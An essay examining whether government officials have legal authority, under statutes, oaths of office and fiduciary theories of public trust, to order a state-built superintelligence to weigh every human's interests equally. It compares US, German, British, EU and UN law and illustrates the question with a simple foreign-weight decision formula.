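# Can state officials lawfully direct a publicly funded AI to serve all of humanity equally?

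## What would it mean for a government's AI to weigh all humans equally?

A humanity-wide mandate is an official instruction that an AI system give every human's interests equal weight, whatever the person's nationality. Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, have proposed roughly this kind of goal for more than twenty years. The earliest of them imagined that a small team of programmers would build the system. If a government builds it instead, public officials would give the instruction. They swear oaths, act under statutes and spend money that a legislature has approved for a particular purpose, and courts can stop them. Nearly all of these controls make officials accountable to the citizens of one country, who are a small minority of the people the AI would serve.

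An official could be morally right that a state's AI ought to count foreigners equally and still have no legal authority to order it to do so. That authority depends on what powers the official holds. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but the legal question is mostly about existing offices and existing law.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, proposed that a superintelligence should start from what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act only where those wishes agree. He included everyone because the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anybody else, and because a goal that favours one group gives every other group a motive to fight over who writes it.

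Yudkowsky tested this on an uncomfortable case, in which terrorists are building a superintelligence and sincerely want not to ruin the future. He would advise them to include the whole world, since he could hardly persuade them to include only his own side, and they would have to give him the same advice. Applied to two rival governments, this reasoning is a fair sketch of the diplomatic case for a humanity-wide mandate.

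Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an explanatory wiki, explicitly gives the people who fund or build the system the same weight as those who have never heard of it. It counts all living humans because this is the simplest line that includes everyone in the current political process. *Aligned to whom?*, a more recent restatement from If Anyone Builds It, defends the same line as an obvious default on which people could agree, without claiming that it is ideal. It treats the whole topic as a distraction while nobody can reliably aim a superintelligence at anything. A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that the default is so obvious, since one could also weight people by their present influence, or count the dead or future generations. Equal weights would also drastically cut the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, which is a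 poor way to win their cooperation. The objection seems stronger for a state project, because the legislators who must approve the funding represent people whose share would shrink.

Yudkowsky allowed a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity to offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so equal weight here doesn't mean one vote per person. He also made it easier to block an action than to start one. His scheme is based on what people would want after reflection, whereas a humanity-wide mandate concerns their interests. The two are related, but a lawyer drafting an instruction would have to choose between them.

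The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a looser standard, the common good principle, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's notes on the book, he held that developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and follow ethical ideals that most people could accept. A version of the principle became the last of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. That version specifies the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization", according to the text of a California resolution on LegiScan. A speaker quoted by the Future of Life Institute thought the principle itself fairly straightforward and saw its main value in having people commit to it before anyone knows who will win and acquires a selfish interest in dropping it. A government that already owns the leading project already has such an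 interest.

Requiring an AI to benefit everyone is a weaker demand than requiring it to weigh everyone equally. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagined a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. They argued that because she shares the risk if somebody builds a superintelligence, fairness requires that she receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. A government could fully meet that requirement and still give each of its own citizens ten times the weight it gives her.

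### The weight on a foreigner

A simple decision rule makes the difference visible. Score each option by

W = (sum of citizens' gains) + w × (sum of foreigners' gains)

and choose the option with the highest W. Losses enter as negative gains. The number w is the foreign weight, the value the rule puts on a foreigner's gain when a citizen's equal gain counts as 1. At w = 0 foreigners don't matter at all, and at w = 1 the rule is equal weighting. (The rule assumes that one can measure different people's gains in a common unit, which is a large assumption in its own right.)

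Suppose option A gives 10 million citizens 1 unit of benefit each, and option B gives 100 million foreigners 0.5 units each. If w is the weight given to a foreigner's benefit relative to a citizen's, A scores 10 million and B scores 50 million times w, so B scores higher only if w exceeds 0.2. An official who counts a foreigner at a tenth of a citizen would therefore pick A, by 10 million to 5 million. Counting everyone equally favors B by five to one.

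The threshold is the gain that citizens give up divided by the gain that foreigners receive. An official with w = 0.25 would choose B, as would one with w = 1. Moving from partial to equal weighting therefore changes only those decisions whose threshold falls between the two weights, and how many there are depends on how rich the state becomes. Bostrom and colleagues considered a state so wealthy that 0.1% of its national income would give everyone on Earth an excellent life. It hardly matters whether such a state gives 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gives something. Citizens give up so little that the threshold approaches zero, and almost any positive w produces the same choice. This argument works well for medicine or income, but much less well for things that stay scarce however rich everyone gets, such as whose city the system defends first or who commands it, where the exact weight would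 still decide the matter.

If every person carries the same weight, each country's share of the total depends on its population. In rounded official estimates, the world has about 8.3 billion people, the United States 342 million, Germany 83.5 million and the United Kingdom a little over 69 million. Americans therefore hold about 4% of the total, Germans 1% and Britons 0.8%. These figures count residents, and excluding the more than 20 million noncitizens who live in the United States lowers the American share to just under 4%.

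Citizens' share of the total weight rises slowly as w falls. At w = 0.2, Americans would hold about 18%. They would reach half only at w = 0.043, where each American counts about 23 times as much as each foreigner. For Germans to reach half, each would have to count about 98 times as much. So even a rule that favours citizens quite heavily leaves them with a minority of the total weight. These shares don't determine who benefits, since a small group with a great deal at stake can still outweigh a large group with little.

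### Three different instructions

People who say that AI should serve humanity may have any of three orders in mind: do foreigners no harm, take their interests into account, or weigh them equally. These orders differ in kind, not just in degree, as two more options show. Under Option C, citizens gain 10 million units and foreigners lose 5 million. Under Option D, citizens lose 4 million units and foreigners gain 5 million.

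| Instruction | A or B? | C or nothing? | D or nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do foreigners no harm (otherwise w = 0) | A | nothing | nothing |
| Take foreigners into account (here w = 0.1) | A | C | nothing |
| Weigh everyone equally (w = 1) | B | C | D |

A no-harm order limits what the system may do. It forbids C outright but gives foreigners no claim to any benefit, so officials remain free to prefer A. Equal weighting permits C, because a citizen's gain can outweigh a foreigner's loss as readily as the reverse. In that one respect, equal weighting protects foreigners less than the no-harm order does.

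Taking foreigners into account is the vaguest of the three. It may mean giving their interests some positive weight w, or it may only require officials to study and record the effects abroad before deciding as they like. Only equal weighting leads to option D, in which the state knowingly leaves its own citizens worse off because foreigners gain slightly more than citizens lose. Most of the legal trouble comes from options like D, and legal authority for a no-harm order doesn't by itself cover them.

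### Following orders or pursuing a mission

The same instruction can have different legal effects depending on the kind of AI system that receives it. An instructed system carries out orders and waits for officials to approve or stop its actions, while an autonomous sovereign system pursues its goals on its own authority. ("Sovereign" here does not mean nationally owned, as it can in "sovereign AI".) Bostrom drew a similar contrast between "genies" and "sovereigns", which the reading group discussed in *Superintelligence 15*.

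In an instructed system, a humanity-wide mandate is something like a standing order to a staff of analysts. When the system calculates that B beats A at w = 1, it recommends B, and an official with the legal power to choose B must approve the decision. With an autonomous sovereign system, officials may make only one such decision, to switch it on, and that act would have to authorize everything the system did afterwards. Whether officials may hand over that much power is a separate question from which weights they may choose.

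Coherent extrapolated volition belongs with the autonomous kind. Arbital describes it as an "autonomous open-ended mission", unsuitable for a first attempt, and advises starting with a system that does limited tasks. Its advocates still kept some human checks. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and gives a single yes or no. In a variant described on Arbital, the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, decide a single up-or-down vote on the result. Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." In a state project, the judge would hold a public office and the contributors would presumably be taxpayers, so somebody would have to settle by law who they are and what their "no" can stop.

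### How an instruction gets its force

An official's order is binding because higher law authorizes it. The constitution sets up the legislature and the executive and limits both. Under it, a statute gives a department a job and the powers to do it, and an appropriation gives the legislature's permission to spend public money on that job. A minister or agency head can then tell staff what AI to build and what goal to give it, but this directive must comply with the constitution, the statute and the appropriation.

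In 1952 President Truman seized America's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the President's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. Article 20 of Germany's Basic Law similarly binds the executive to law and justice. The United Kingdom has no single constitutional text, and its ministers act under statutes or the Crown's remaining prerogative powers, with money that Parliament votes.

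Suppose Congress funds a programme "to strengthen national security and economic competitiveness", and the secretary in charge orders its engineers to set w = 1. The statute doesn't mention humanity. She might argue that a system the rest of the world trusts is less likely to provoke sabotage or a race, so equal weighting is the best way to keep Americans safe. That may well be true, but it makes equal weighting a means to a national end. If the intelligence agencies later concluded that w = 0.3 would keep Americans safer, the same statute would favour 0.3. A mandate to weigh everyone equally even when that disadvantages the nation needs a stronger legal basis.

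The wording of the statute also matters for real proposals. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, studied what would happen if the US government brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks) into one project under its direct control. She thought the government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that promote the national defense, though she noted that lawyers disagree about how much the Act allows. A project created under the Act would have a national purpose in its legal basis from the start.

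### What governments say their AI is for

None of the four American, Chinese and EU policy texts described here directs officials to count a foreigner's interests equally with a citizen's. In an executive order of January 2025, President Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order does not limit that flourishing to Americans. China's 2017 development plan aims to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, but its July 2025 action plan on global AI governance presents AI as a potential public good for all humanity. Of the four texts, the action plan comes closest to the common good principle. The EU's AI Act of 2024 aims to improve the internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and it covers affected persons located in the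 Union, whatever their nationality.

In June 2026 the United States restricted access to two AI models by nationality. A private Commerce Department letter of June 12 required Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to get permission before any foreign national used Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Chow (2026) reported the order the next day in the South China Morning Post article *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Anthropic's statement, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, confirmed that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company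 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The export controls do not necessarily mean that the government set w at zero, because keeping a hacking tool out of circulation may protect foreigners as well. The stated worry, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), was that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls were also short-lived, as Commerce let selected American organizations back onto Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30. But the reason given for lifting them was national. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls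 on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Ghaffary and Eastland also noted open legal questions about whether export controls can govern access to a model at all.

Anthropic remained a private company throughout the episode. Officials could decide who was allowed to use Fable 5, but the letter did not specify whose interests the model should weigh. Public ownership would let officials make that choice, and there were calls for public ownership of AI companies in 2026. A congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, had already urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts. The commission wanted the United States to win a race to artificial general intelligence, which is a different goal from building an AI that weighs all humans equally and so gives Americans 4% of the weight.

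## To whom do officials swear their oaths?

The secretary who sets w = 1 under a national security statute will have sworn an oath when she took office. Her critics would probably quote it first, because it is short and public and seems to settle whom she works for. To whom or what officials swear loyalty depends on the country. American officials promise it to a constitution, German ministers to a people and British ministers to a monarch. EU and UN officials promise independence from governments, but they don't swear to serve humanity either.

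### What officials promise

In the oath prescribed by Article II of the US Constitution, the President swears to "faithfully execute the Office of President of the United States" and to "preserve, protect and defend the Constitution". Article VI requires legislators and all other federal and state officers to swear support for the Constitution but leaves the wording open, as Federal News Network's *I do solemnly swear* (2021) explains. Congress chose the words for federal officers in 5 U.S.C. § 3331, which the Indian Health Service's *Personnel Delegation #19* reprints. Those officers swear to defend the Constitution "against all enemies, foreign and domestic", to bear it "true faith and allegiance", and to "well and faithfully discharge the duties of the office". Neither oath mentions the American people, and the only reference to foreigners is as possible enemies of the Constitution, alongside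 domestic ones.

An oath to a constitution forbids only what that constitution forbids, so a President who counts foreigners equally breaks it only if some other clause rules out equal weighting. The preamble refers to securing liberty "to ourselves and our Posterity", but the Supreme Court refused in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) to treat it as a source of government power, so it is also a weak basis for limiting that power. The promise to discharge the duties of the office probably matters more. Statutes define most of those duties, so an officer who disregards her statute arguably breaks her oath as well.

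Under Article 56 of Germany's Basic Law, by contrast, the Federal President first swears to "dedicate my efforts to the well-being of the German people", to promote their welfare and to "protect them from harm" (quoted from the English text on Legislationline). The President then promises to uphold the Basic Law and federal statutes, to perform the duties of the office conscientiously and to "do justice to all". The Chancellor and ministers swear the same oath under Article 64. The German for the promise to promote the people's welfare, *seinen Nutzen mehren*, is a little blunter and means roughly "increase its benefit".

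The German oath gives opponents of equal weighting the strongest textual argument of any oath compared here. A German system set to w = 1 would sooner or later recommend something like option D, in which citizens lose so that foreigners can gain slightly more. A minister who approved D would knowingly let harm come to the people she swore to protect from it. Option B, which gives up a gain for citizens in favour of a larger one for foreigners, is hard to reconcile with her promise to increase citizens' benefit.

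Under the Promissory Oaths Act 1868, senior British ministers swear to "bear true allegiance" to the King, his heirs and successors "according to law", and to "well and truly serve" him in their office. The oath mentions neither a people nor a constitution. By convention, the King acts on ministers' advice, so the oath constrains them mainly through the words "according to law", and Parliament can change the law.

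An official can be independent of every national government without owing anything directly to humanity. Members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, give a solemn undertaking under Article 245 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union requires them to promote the Union's general interest and, in paragraph 3, to take no instructions from any government. An Estonian commissioner may not favour Estonians, so w is close to 1 among the citizens of the 27 member states. The undertaking does not specify how much weight everyone else should get. Article 100 of the UN Charter likewise forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and makes them responsible only to the organization. Their declaration of office commits them to the interests of the United Nations, whose members are states.

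### Does an oath add any duty of its own?

German constitutional lawyers mostly think that the oath of office creates no legal duties of its own. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2018), the German parliament's research service, considered whether the law punishes a Chancellor who breaks the oath. They concluded that the oath has no legal effects, and that breaking it adds nothing legally to the breach of a specific official duty. They relied partly on a commentary by Roman Herzog, a constitutional lawyer who swore the same oath as Federal President in 1994. Herzog doubted that anyone could derive concrete instructions from the oath's wording.

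Haensle (2009), in *Amtseid à la Obama*, found that commentators agree almost unanimously that taking office does not depend on the oath, but that they usually call this the general view without giving reasons. He argued that the oath can hardly be the source of officials' powers, because the Federal President, the Chancellor and the ministers all swear identical words but have entirely different powers. He also pointed out that civil servants acquire their status by appointment, not by swearing. A minister who refuses the oath still holds office, and on the prevailing view her official acts are improper but effective. If an unsworn minister can sign an effective order, it is hard to see how the oath alone could make a sworn minister's order ineffective.

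Haensle also recounts an awkward precedent on the other side. Under the Nazi regime, every civil servant had to swear personal loyalty to Hitler. In 1953 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this oath had given their employment a new legal basis, which depended on the regime, and that all the appointments had therefore lapsed on 8 May 1945. So an oath can have legal effect when a state makes it the basis of public employment. The drafters of the Basic Law did not do this. They took most of their oath's wording from the Weimar constitution of 1919 and added a duty to defend the Basic Law.

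Breaking the German oath isn't perjury either. Haensle distinguishes an oath that a statement is true from an oath to do something in future, and the Article 56 oath is the second kind. The remaining sanctions are mostly political. The Bundestag or Bundesrat, the two legislative chambers, can impeach the Federal President by a two-thirds vote for wilfully violating the Basic Law or a federal statute, and the Constitutional Court can then remove him. No such procedure exists for a Chancellor or a minister. The Bundestag could bring a dispute between state organs before the court, but a win would result only in a declaration of what the constitution requires. It can also elect a new Chancellor under Article 67, whether or not the current one has broken the oath.

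American judges have taken much the same view of American oaths. A Massachusetts hospital employee lost her job for refusing to swear that she would "uphold and defend" the state and federal constitutions and oppose the violent overthrow of the government. In *Cole v. Richardson* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the state's requirement because it read the oath narrowly, as a commitment to live by constitutional processes. It quoted Justice Harlan's earlier opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, that such general terms do not impose "obligations of specific, positive action on oath takers". He thought a broader reading might make the oath unconstitutionally vague. The only punishment available was for perjury, which required a knowing falsehood, so an employee who swore sincerely and later changed her mind would have committed no crime. The Court described the purpose of the two federal constitutional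 oaths in the same way, according to Casebriefs' *Cole v. Richardson*.

Some scholars find more meaning in the President's promise of *faithful* execution and connect it with the theory that government is a trust. Congress has also invoked the oath, in articles of impeachment that accused Presidents Clinton and Trump of violating it. Senators judge that accusation and can give the oath whatever meaning two-thirds of them agree on.

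The EU comes closest to letting a court enforce its officials' promises. Under Article 245, the Court of Justice can force a commissioner to retire or take away their pension for breaching the obligations of office. In 2006 it found that Édith Cresson, a former commissioner, had breached those obligations by favouring an acquaintance, but it let her keep her pension. Even in the EU, the duties come from the treaty, and the undertaking that commissioners give repeats them.

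Oaths still have a purpose, which Haensle describes as moral self-binding, a last inner barrier for someone tempted to betray the constitution. A minister who sincerely believes that Article 56 forbids equal weighting may refuse to sign a lawful order, and a state project with several such ministers would be hard to carry out. This barrier works best with an instructed system, because with an autonomous sovereign system it operates only once, when somebody switches the system on.

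### Does "the German people" leave everyone else out?

If a court did enforce the wording of Article 56, it would first have to read "the well-being of the German people" as *only* the well-being of the German people, and there are several reasons to reject that reading. The same sentence ends with a promise of justice to all (*gegen jedermann*, literally "toward everyone"). More than ten million foreigners live in Germany, and nobody supposes that a health minister breaks her oath by protecting them from an epidemic. Since 1961 Germany has also had a ministry for development aid, whose ministers swear the same oath and work on projects abroad.

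The oath also includes a promise to uphold the Basic Law, whose commitments extend beyond Germany. Its preamble commits the German people to world peace, and Article 1 acknowledges human rights as the basis of every community in the world. In his foreword to the German Bundestag's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (2001), the Federal President pointed out that Article 1 protects human dignity and not the dignity of the German people.

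These arguments defeat the claim that w must be zero, since they show that a minister may help foreigners, perhaps a great deal. They don't show that w may equal 1. Development aid is a small part of the budget, and governments often defend it as good for Germany too. "Justice to all" most naturally means fair and lawful treatment, which a minister can give to people whose interests she ranks second. It would also be odd to say that she dedicates her efforts to a group if she gives its members no priority over anyone else.

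The best reply is to judge the policy as a whole rather than each decision separately. If equal weighting prevented a war over who controls the system, or persuaded other states to count Germans equally in theirs, Germans might gain much more than they lost in cases like option D. A minister could then sign in good conscience. But she would be relying on a prediction about German interests to keep her oath, and if the prediction failed she would have to lower w. The objection to *unconditional* equal weighting therefore still seems to me right as a reading of the text, though a German court is unlikely to enforce it.

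### Public service as a public trust

American civil servants are also bound by a regulation that does mention citizens. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Basic obligation of public service*, 5 C.F.R. § 2635.101, begins "Public service is a public trust." Each employee owes it to the government "and its citizens" to put loyalty to the Constitution, the law and ethics ahead of private gain. A critic of the mandate might cite the reference to citizens, but the duty is to put that loyalty ahead of *private gain*, and an official who counts foreigners equally isn't enriching herself. A companion rule on FindLaw, 5 C.F.R. § 2638.102, directs employees to act "in the public's interest". That presumably means the American public, but the rule belongs to an ethics programme aimed at favouritism and misuse of office.

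The detailed principles in § 2635.101 are more of a threat to the secretary. Employees may not knowingly make unauthorized promises that purport to bind the government, or use federal property for unauthorized activities. She could breach the first rule if she assured other governments, without authority, that the system would count their people equally. She could breach the second if she used federal computers for that purpose without authority. Either breach would result from her lack of authority, regardless of the nationality of those who benefit.

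Under § 2635.106, a violation may be cause for discipline, including reprimand, suspension, demotion or removal. The MSPB, the board that hears federal employees' appeals against discipline, notes that supervisors must meet a higher standard than ordinary staff. An employee who disclosed all the relevant facts and relied in good faith on an ethics official's advice cannot be disciplined under these rules. Section 2635.106 also gives outsiders no right to sue, so a taxpayer could not use the regulation to stop the mandate. Apart from its rules on gifts, the regulation doesn't cover the President, who can remove a cabinet secretary at will. A secretary who signed the mandate on the President's orders would be very unlikely to face discipline for it.

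### Signing the mandate

Suppose each official signs an order setting w = 1, and consider two cases. In the first, a valid statute clearly authorizes the order, and in the second, the official relies only on the ordinary powers of the office. For the EU and the UN, the equivalent of a statute is a valid act of the organization.

| Official | With a statute | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| US President | Keeps the oath by carrying out the law | Depends on whether Article II alone gives the power |
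| Other US officer | Keeps the oath, since the order is now a duty of the office | Arguably breaks it by exceeding the office; may face discipline |
| German minister | Keeps the promise to uphold federal law; tension with "German people" remains | The same tension, with no statute to answer it; political sanctions |
| British minister | Acts "according to law" | Depends on existing powers; allegiance adds nothing |
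| EU commissioner | Consistent with independence | Must show that it serves the Union's general interest |
| UN official | Consistent with Article 100 | Exceeds the mandate; clear breach if a government gave the instruction |

In most rows the answer depends on the statute. President Truman had sworn the same oath as every other President, but he lost the steel seizure case because he had no authority to seize the mills. A UN official who set w = 1 because Washington told her to would breach the independence requirement in Article 100 of the UN Charter, even if the order was excellent for humanity.

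Germany is the only case where an opponent could still use the oath against a statute. The oath is in Article 56 of the Basic Law, which ranks above ordinary legislation, so perhaps the Bundestag cannot order a minister to do what her oath rules out. But the oath binds only the people who take it, and members of the Bundestag take no oath of office. Article 38 makes them representatives of the whole people, answerable to their consciences.

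The Federal President does take the oath, and he must sign a bill before it becomes law. German lawyers have long argued over whether he may refuse to sign a bill he thinks unconstitutional, and some have cited his oath as a reason. The standard reply is that this argument is circular, because he swears to defend the Basic Law with the powers he already has, and the oath does not define those powers. The same reply would apply if he cited his promise to the German people as grounds for refusing to sign a mandate for the AI to serve all of humanity equally. He would need to find a conflict with another part of the Basic Law. The two chambers could also amend the oath by a two-thirds vote in each, provided that they left the principles of Articles 1 and 20 intact.

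## Is a government a trustee for its own citizens?

Even if Germany's two chambers amended the oath, many lawyers would say that officials still owe loyalty to the people they govern because of the kind of power they hold. A government runs an army and a treasury for citizens who can't run them directly, much as a trustee manages money for children who can't manage it themselves. If that comparison has legal force, a secretary who sets w = 1 is giving away something that belongs to the citizens.

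### What a trustee owes

In private law, a trustee is a fiduciary, someone with discretionary power over another person's affairs who must use it loyally and carefully for that person, the beneficiary. Company directors, guardians and lawyers are fiduciaries too. For example, a trustee might hold $1 million for two orphaned children, with discretion over how to spend it on their education. He can choose their schools, and the trust deed names the children as his beneficiaries.

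His duty of loyalty is strict. Without proper consent, he may not enter a deal in which his own interest conflicts with the children's, and he must hand over any unauthorized profit. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016) point out in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, citing English cases going back to 1896, that he can break both rules in good faith. The duty of care concerns how he decides. He must identify the problem, compare the options and have a reasonable basis for his choice.

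Suppose he learns that a neighbour's child would gain five times as much from $100,000 as either orphan would. He still may not give her the money, even though he would keep nothing for himself and total welfare would rise. Trustees must be even-handed only among their beneficiaries. He could have made the gift if the deed had allowed gifts to neighbours.

### Public office as a trust

*Fiduciary Government*, by Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues, traces the idea of government as a trustee from Plato and Cicero to John Locke, who in 1690 described legislative power as "a fiduciary power to act for certain ends". James Madison called the federal and state governments "different agents and trustees of the people". Several early American constitutions used similar words, including Maryland's of 1776, which made public officials trustees of the public.

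Government officials resemble trustees in substance as well as language, because they have wide discretion over the money and safety of people who depend on them and can't easily leave. Some modern scholars conclude that the US Constitution itself creates fiduciary duties. Their main critics, Bray and Miller (2020), set out the competing versions of this view in *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*.

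Robert Natelson finds five duties for officials in the Constitution: to follow instructions, take reasonable care, be loyal, treat citizens impartially and account for their actions. He ties each duty to particular clauses, such as those on regular elections and impeachment for the duty to account. Gary Lawson and Guy Seidman compare the Constitution to a power of attorney, a document that authorizes one person to act for another. In their reading, officials act on behalf of "We the People", according to Law & Liberty's *Getting to the Essence of the 1787 Document*.

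Andrew Kent, Ethan Leib and Jed Shugerman make a more cautious claim about Article II, which requires the President to swear to execute the office faithfully and to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. They collected centuries of English and American oaths of office and found that "faithful execution" had three main meanings: an officer had to stay within the powers of the office, take no unauthorized profit from it, and act diligently and in good faith. These duties closely resemble those of a modern fiduciary, though they usually say only that the President is like one.

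### Why equal weighting looks disloyal

An opponent of the humanity-wide mandate could argue that citizens pay for the system and must obey the government that owns it, and that officials hold this money and power for the citizens' benefit. On this view, loyalty to a beneficiary requires at least putting her ahead of a stranger when their interests conflict, but at w = 1 an American gets the same consideration as a stranger. Under option D, officials would knowingly harm their own beneficiaries. If the trustee of a fund for orphans gave them only 4% of the weight in decisions about it, a court would remove him, however much good he did for others.

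An opponent of equal weighting can also cite the rule against divided loyalty. A solicitor may not act for both the buyer and the seller of a house unless both give informed consent, because she can't seek both a high price and a low one. On this argument, an official who adopts equal weighting takes on about eight billion new clients, whose interests sometimes conflict with those of the citizens she already serves, without asking those citizens for their consent.

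An official acting on her own authority would have trouble answering this argument, but it is much weaker against one who acts under a statute. Divided loyalty is permissible if the beneficiary consents, and a people usually consents through its legislature. Natelson's list also starts with the duty to follow instructions, so if Congress validly orders w = 1, a secretary who quietly programs 0.3 is being disloyal. The opponent then has to claim that members of Congress are also fiduciaries and breached their duty when they voted, which is much harder to establish.

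Kent, Leib and Shugerman's three duties support the opponent's case no more than the federal ethics rules did. The secretary takes no profit and may be entirely diligent and sincere, so the only duty she might be breaching is the duty to stay within her powers.

The argument also assumes that citizens are the only beneficiaries. In private law, the trust deed identifies the beneficiaries, but public law has no agreed equivalent. Criddle and colleagues note that a state legislator could plausibly be a fiduciary for the people who voted for her, all citizens of her state, all citizens of the nation, or a wider public that includes noncitizens and people not yet born. Under Criddle and Fox-Decent's test of legitimacy, officials must be able to present the state's actions as taken on behalf of everyone subject to its power. In ordinary government that mostly means residents, including foreign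 ones. But a superintelligence might exercise power over everyone on Earth, and under this test its operators would then have to act on everyone's behalf. Criddle and Fox-Decent go further and treat states as trustees of humanity even without such a machine. Even so, beneficiaries aren't guaranteed equal shares, since a trust deed can give one child more than another.

### Metaphor or law?

Bray and Miller think the idea that a government is a trustee takes a figure of speech literally. Cicero wrote that governing is *like* the office of a trustee. Locke spoke of a trust, but he thought the people, not a court, would judge a breach of it, and they could remove their rulers.

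The critics also object that no lawyer in 1789 knew of a general "fiduciary law", which scholars assembled only in the last fifty years or so. Separate rules governed trustees, agents and guardians, with different remedies. A principal who sued a dishonest agent could get a jury and punitive damages, while the beneficiary of a trust went before a judge alone and traditionally could not get punitive damages. So it matters whether the Constitution is a trust, an agency or a power of attorney, and those who read it as a fiduciary document disagree about which it is. Lawson and Seidman reply that the differences don't affect their project, and they postpone the question of enforcement. Kent, Leib and Shugerman reply that they never claimed the framers adopted private law ready-made, and that the President's duties come at least as much from an older law of public office.

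That second reply preserves much of the historical argument, but it doesn't give anyone grounds to sue. Bray and Miller found no evidence that courts had ever enforced fiduciary duties grounded in the Constitution, and they argue that a duty with no known remedy probably isn't the kind that private law recognizes. They are also suspicious of how convenient the theory has been. Some scholars used it against President Obama's health care law, and others against alleged self-dealing by President Trump. Lawyers could likewise derive either w = 0 or w = 1 from it.

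The Supreme Court has sometimes used trust language in deciding cases, including two that Criddle and Fox-Decent cite. In *Trist v. Child* (1874) it refused to enforce a contract to lobby Congress for a fee, and said that all public stations are trusts. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1879) it let Mississippi outlaw a lottery that the state had earlier chartered, reasoning that the power of governing is a trust that a legislature can't sign away. In both cases the Court was protecting public decisions from private buyers. Neither decision covers how much weight officials should give foreigners' interests.

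Bray and Miller agree that public officials are morally obliged to serve the interests of the people, and Miller has elsewhere defended a thin version of fiduciary government as political morality. So their critique rules out a fiduciary lawsuit against equal weighting but does not affect the moral complaint against it.

### Beneficiaries who disagree

Davis, in *The false promise of fiduciary government*, objects that officials don't resemble trustees. A trustee serves a small, definite group with a reasonably clear common goal, such as growing a fund, while a government serves millions of people who want incompatible things and has no single quantity it could maximize for them. The comparison is either so general that it restates the familiar problems of public law in new words, or it imports strict private rules that no politician could follow. Davis thinks federal experiments support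 this objection. Narrow rules against corruption and self-dealing give the theory little support, and the problems became acute where courts tried broader fiduciary duties.

A humanity-wide mandate complicates this objection because it would give the AI a single quantity to maximize, W, and therefore the clear goal that Davis finds missing from government. But somebody has to choose w before the AI can calculate W, and fiduciary law offers no method for choosing w.

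Criddle and Fox-Decent, as summarized by Criddle and colleagues, answer the point about conflicting interests by arguing that many ordinary fiduciaries have a "dual commission", or two mandates at once. A lawyer serves her client, but her duties to the public limit what she may do for the client. Legislators serve their constituents subject to a duty to the whole nation. Because such fiduciaries cannot give anyone undivided loyalty, they must instead show fair and reasonable regard for everyone concerned.

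Supporters of equal weighting could borrow this structure and say that officials serve citizens subject to a duty to humanity, but that argument doesn't establish w = 1. A lawyer may not lie to the court to help her client, but she still gives her client's interests more weight than her opponent's. Her public duty is more like the no-harm order.

Leib and Galoob object to Criddle and Fox-Decent on different grounds. In their view, a fiduciary must not only produce good results for the beneficiary but also care about the beneficiary's interests for their own sake and keep looking for new information about them. They imagine a fiduciary who serves her beneficiary well, but only because the two share a religion, and they judge that she falls short. A secretary committed to equal weighting seems to fall short in the same way. She serves Americans well enough, but only because they are human beings,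 and she would do the same for anyone.

Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that the law doesn't examine motives like this. The rules against conflicts and unauthorized profits apply whatever the fiduciary was thinking, and a court can't order someone to feel loyal. The fiduciary must show due regard for her instructions and her beneficiaries' interests, and be able to justify her decision in those terms. This seems to describe the cases accurately, and it helps the secretary, because she can defend her order without proving her motives.

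The same exchange discusses a hypothetical from Galoob and Leib's earlier work, in which hedge fund managers let a program make all the investment decisions. Galoob and Leib thought the managers might be disloyal even if they obeyed every rule about conflicts and profits, and so might have to give up their commissions. Criddle and Fox-Decent knew of no real case like it, although algorithmic trading is common. If Galoob and Leib are right, officials who switched on an autonomous sovereign system would be disloyal at any value of w, even w = 0, because they would have stopped thinking about their beneficiaries.

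### When English judges took it literally

English courts have decided local government cases by comparing councils to trustees. Councils used to raise much of their money from "rates", a local tax on property, and judges held that councils owed a fiduciary duty to the people who paid it.

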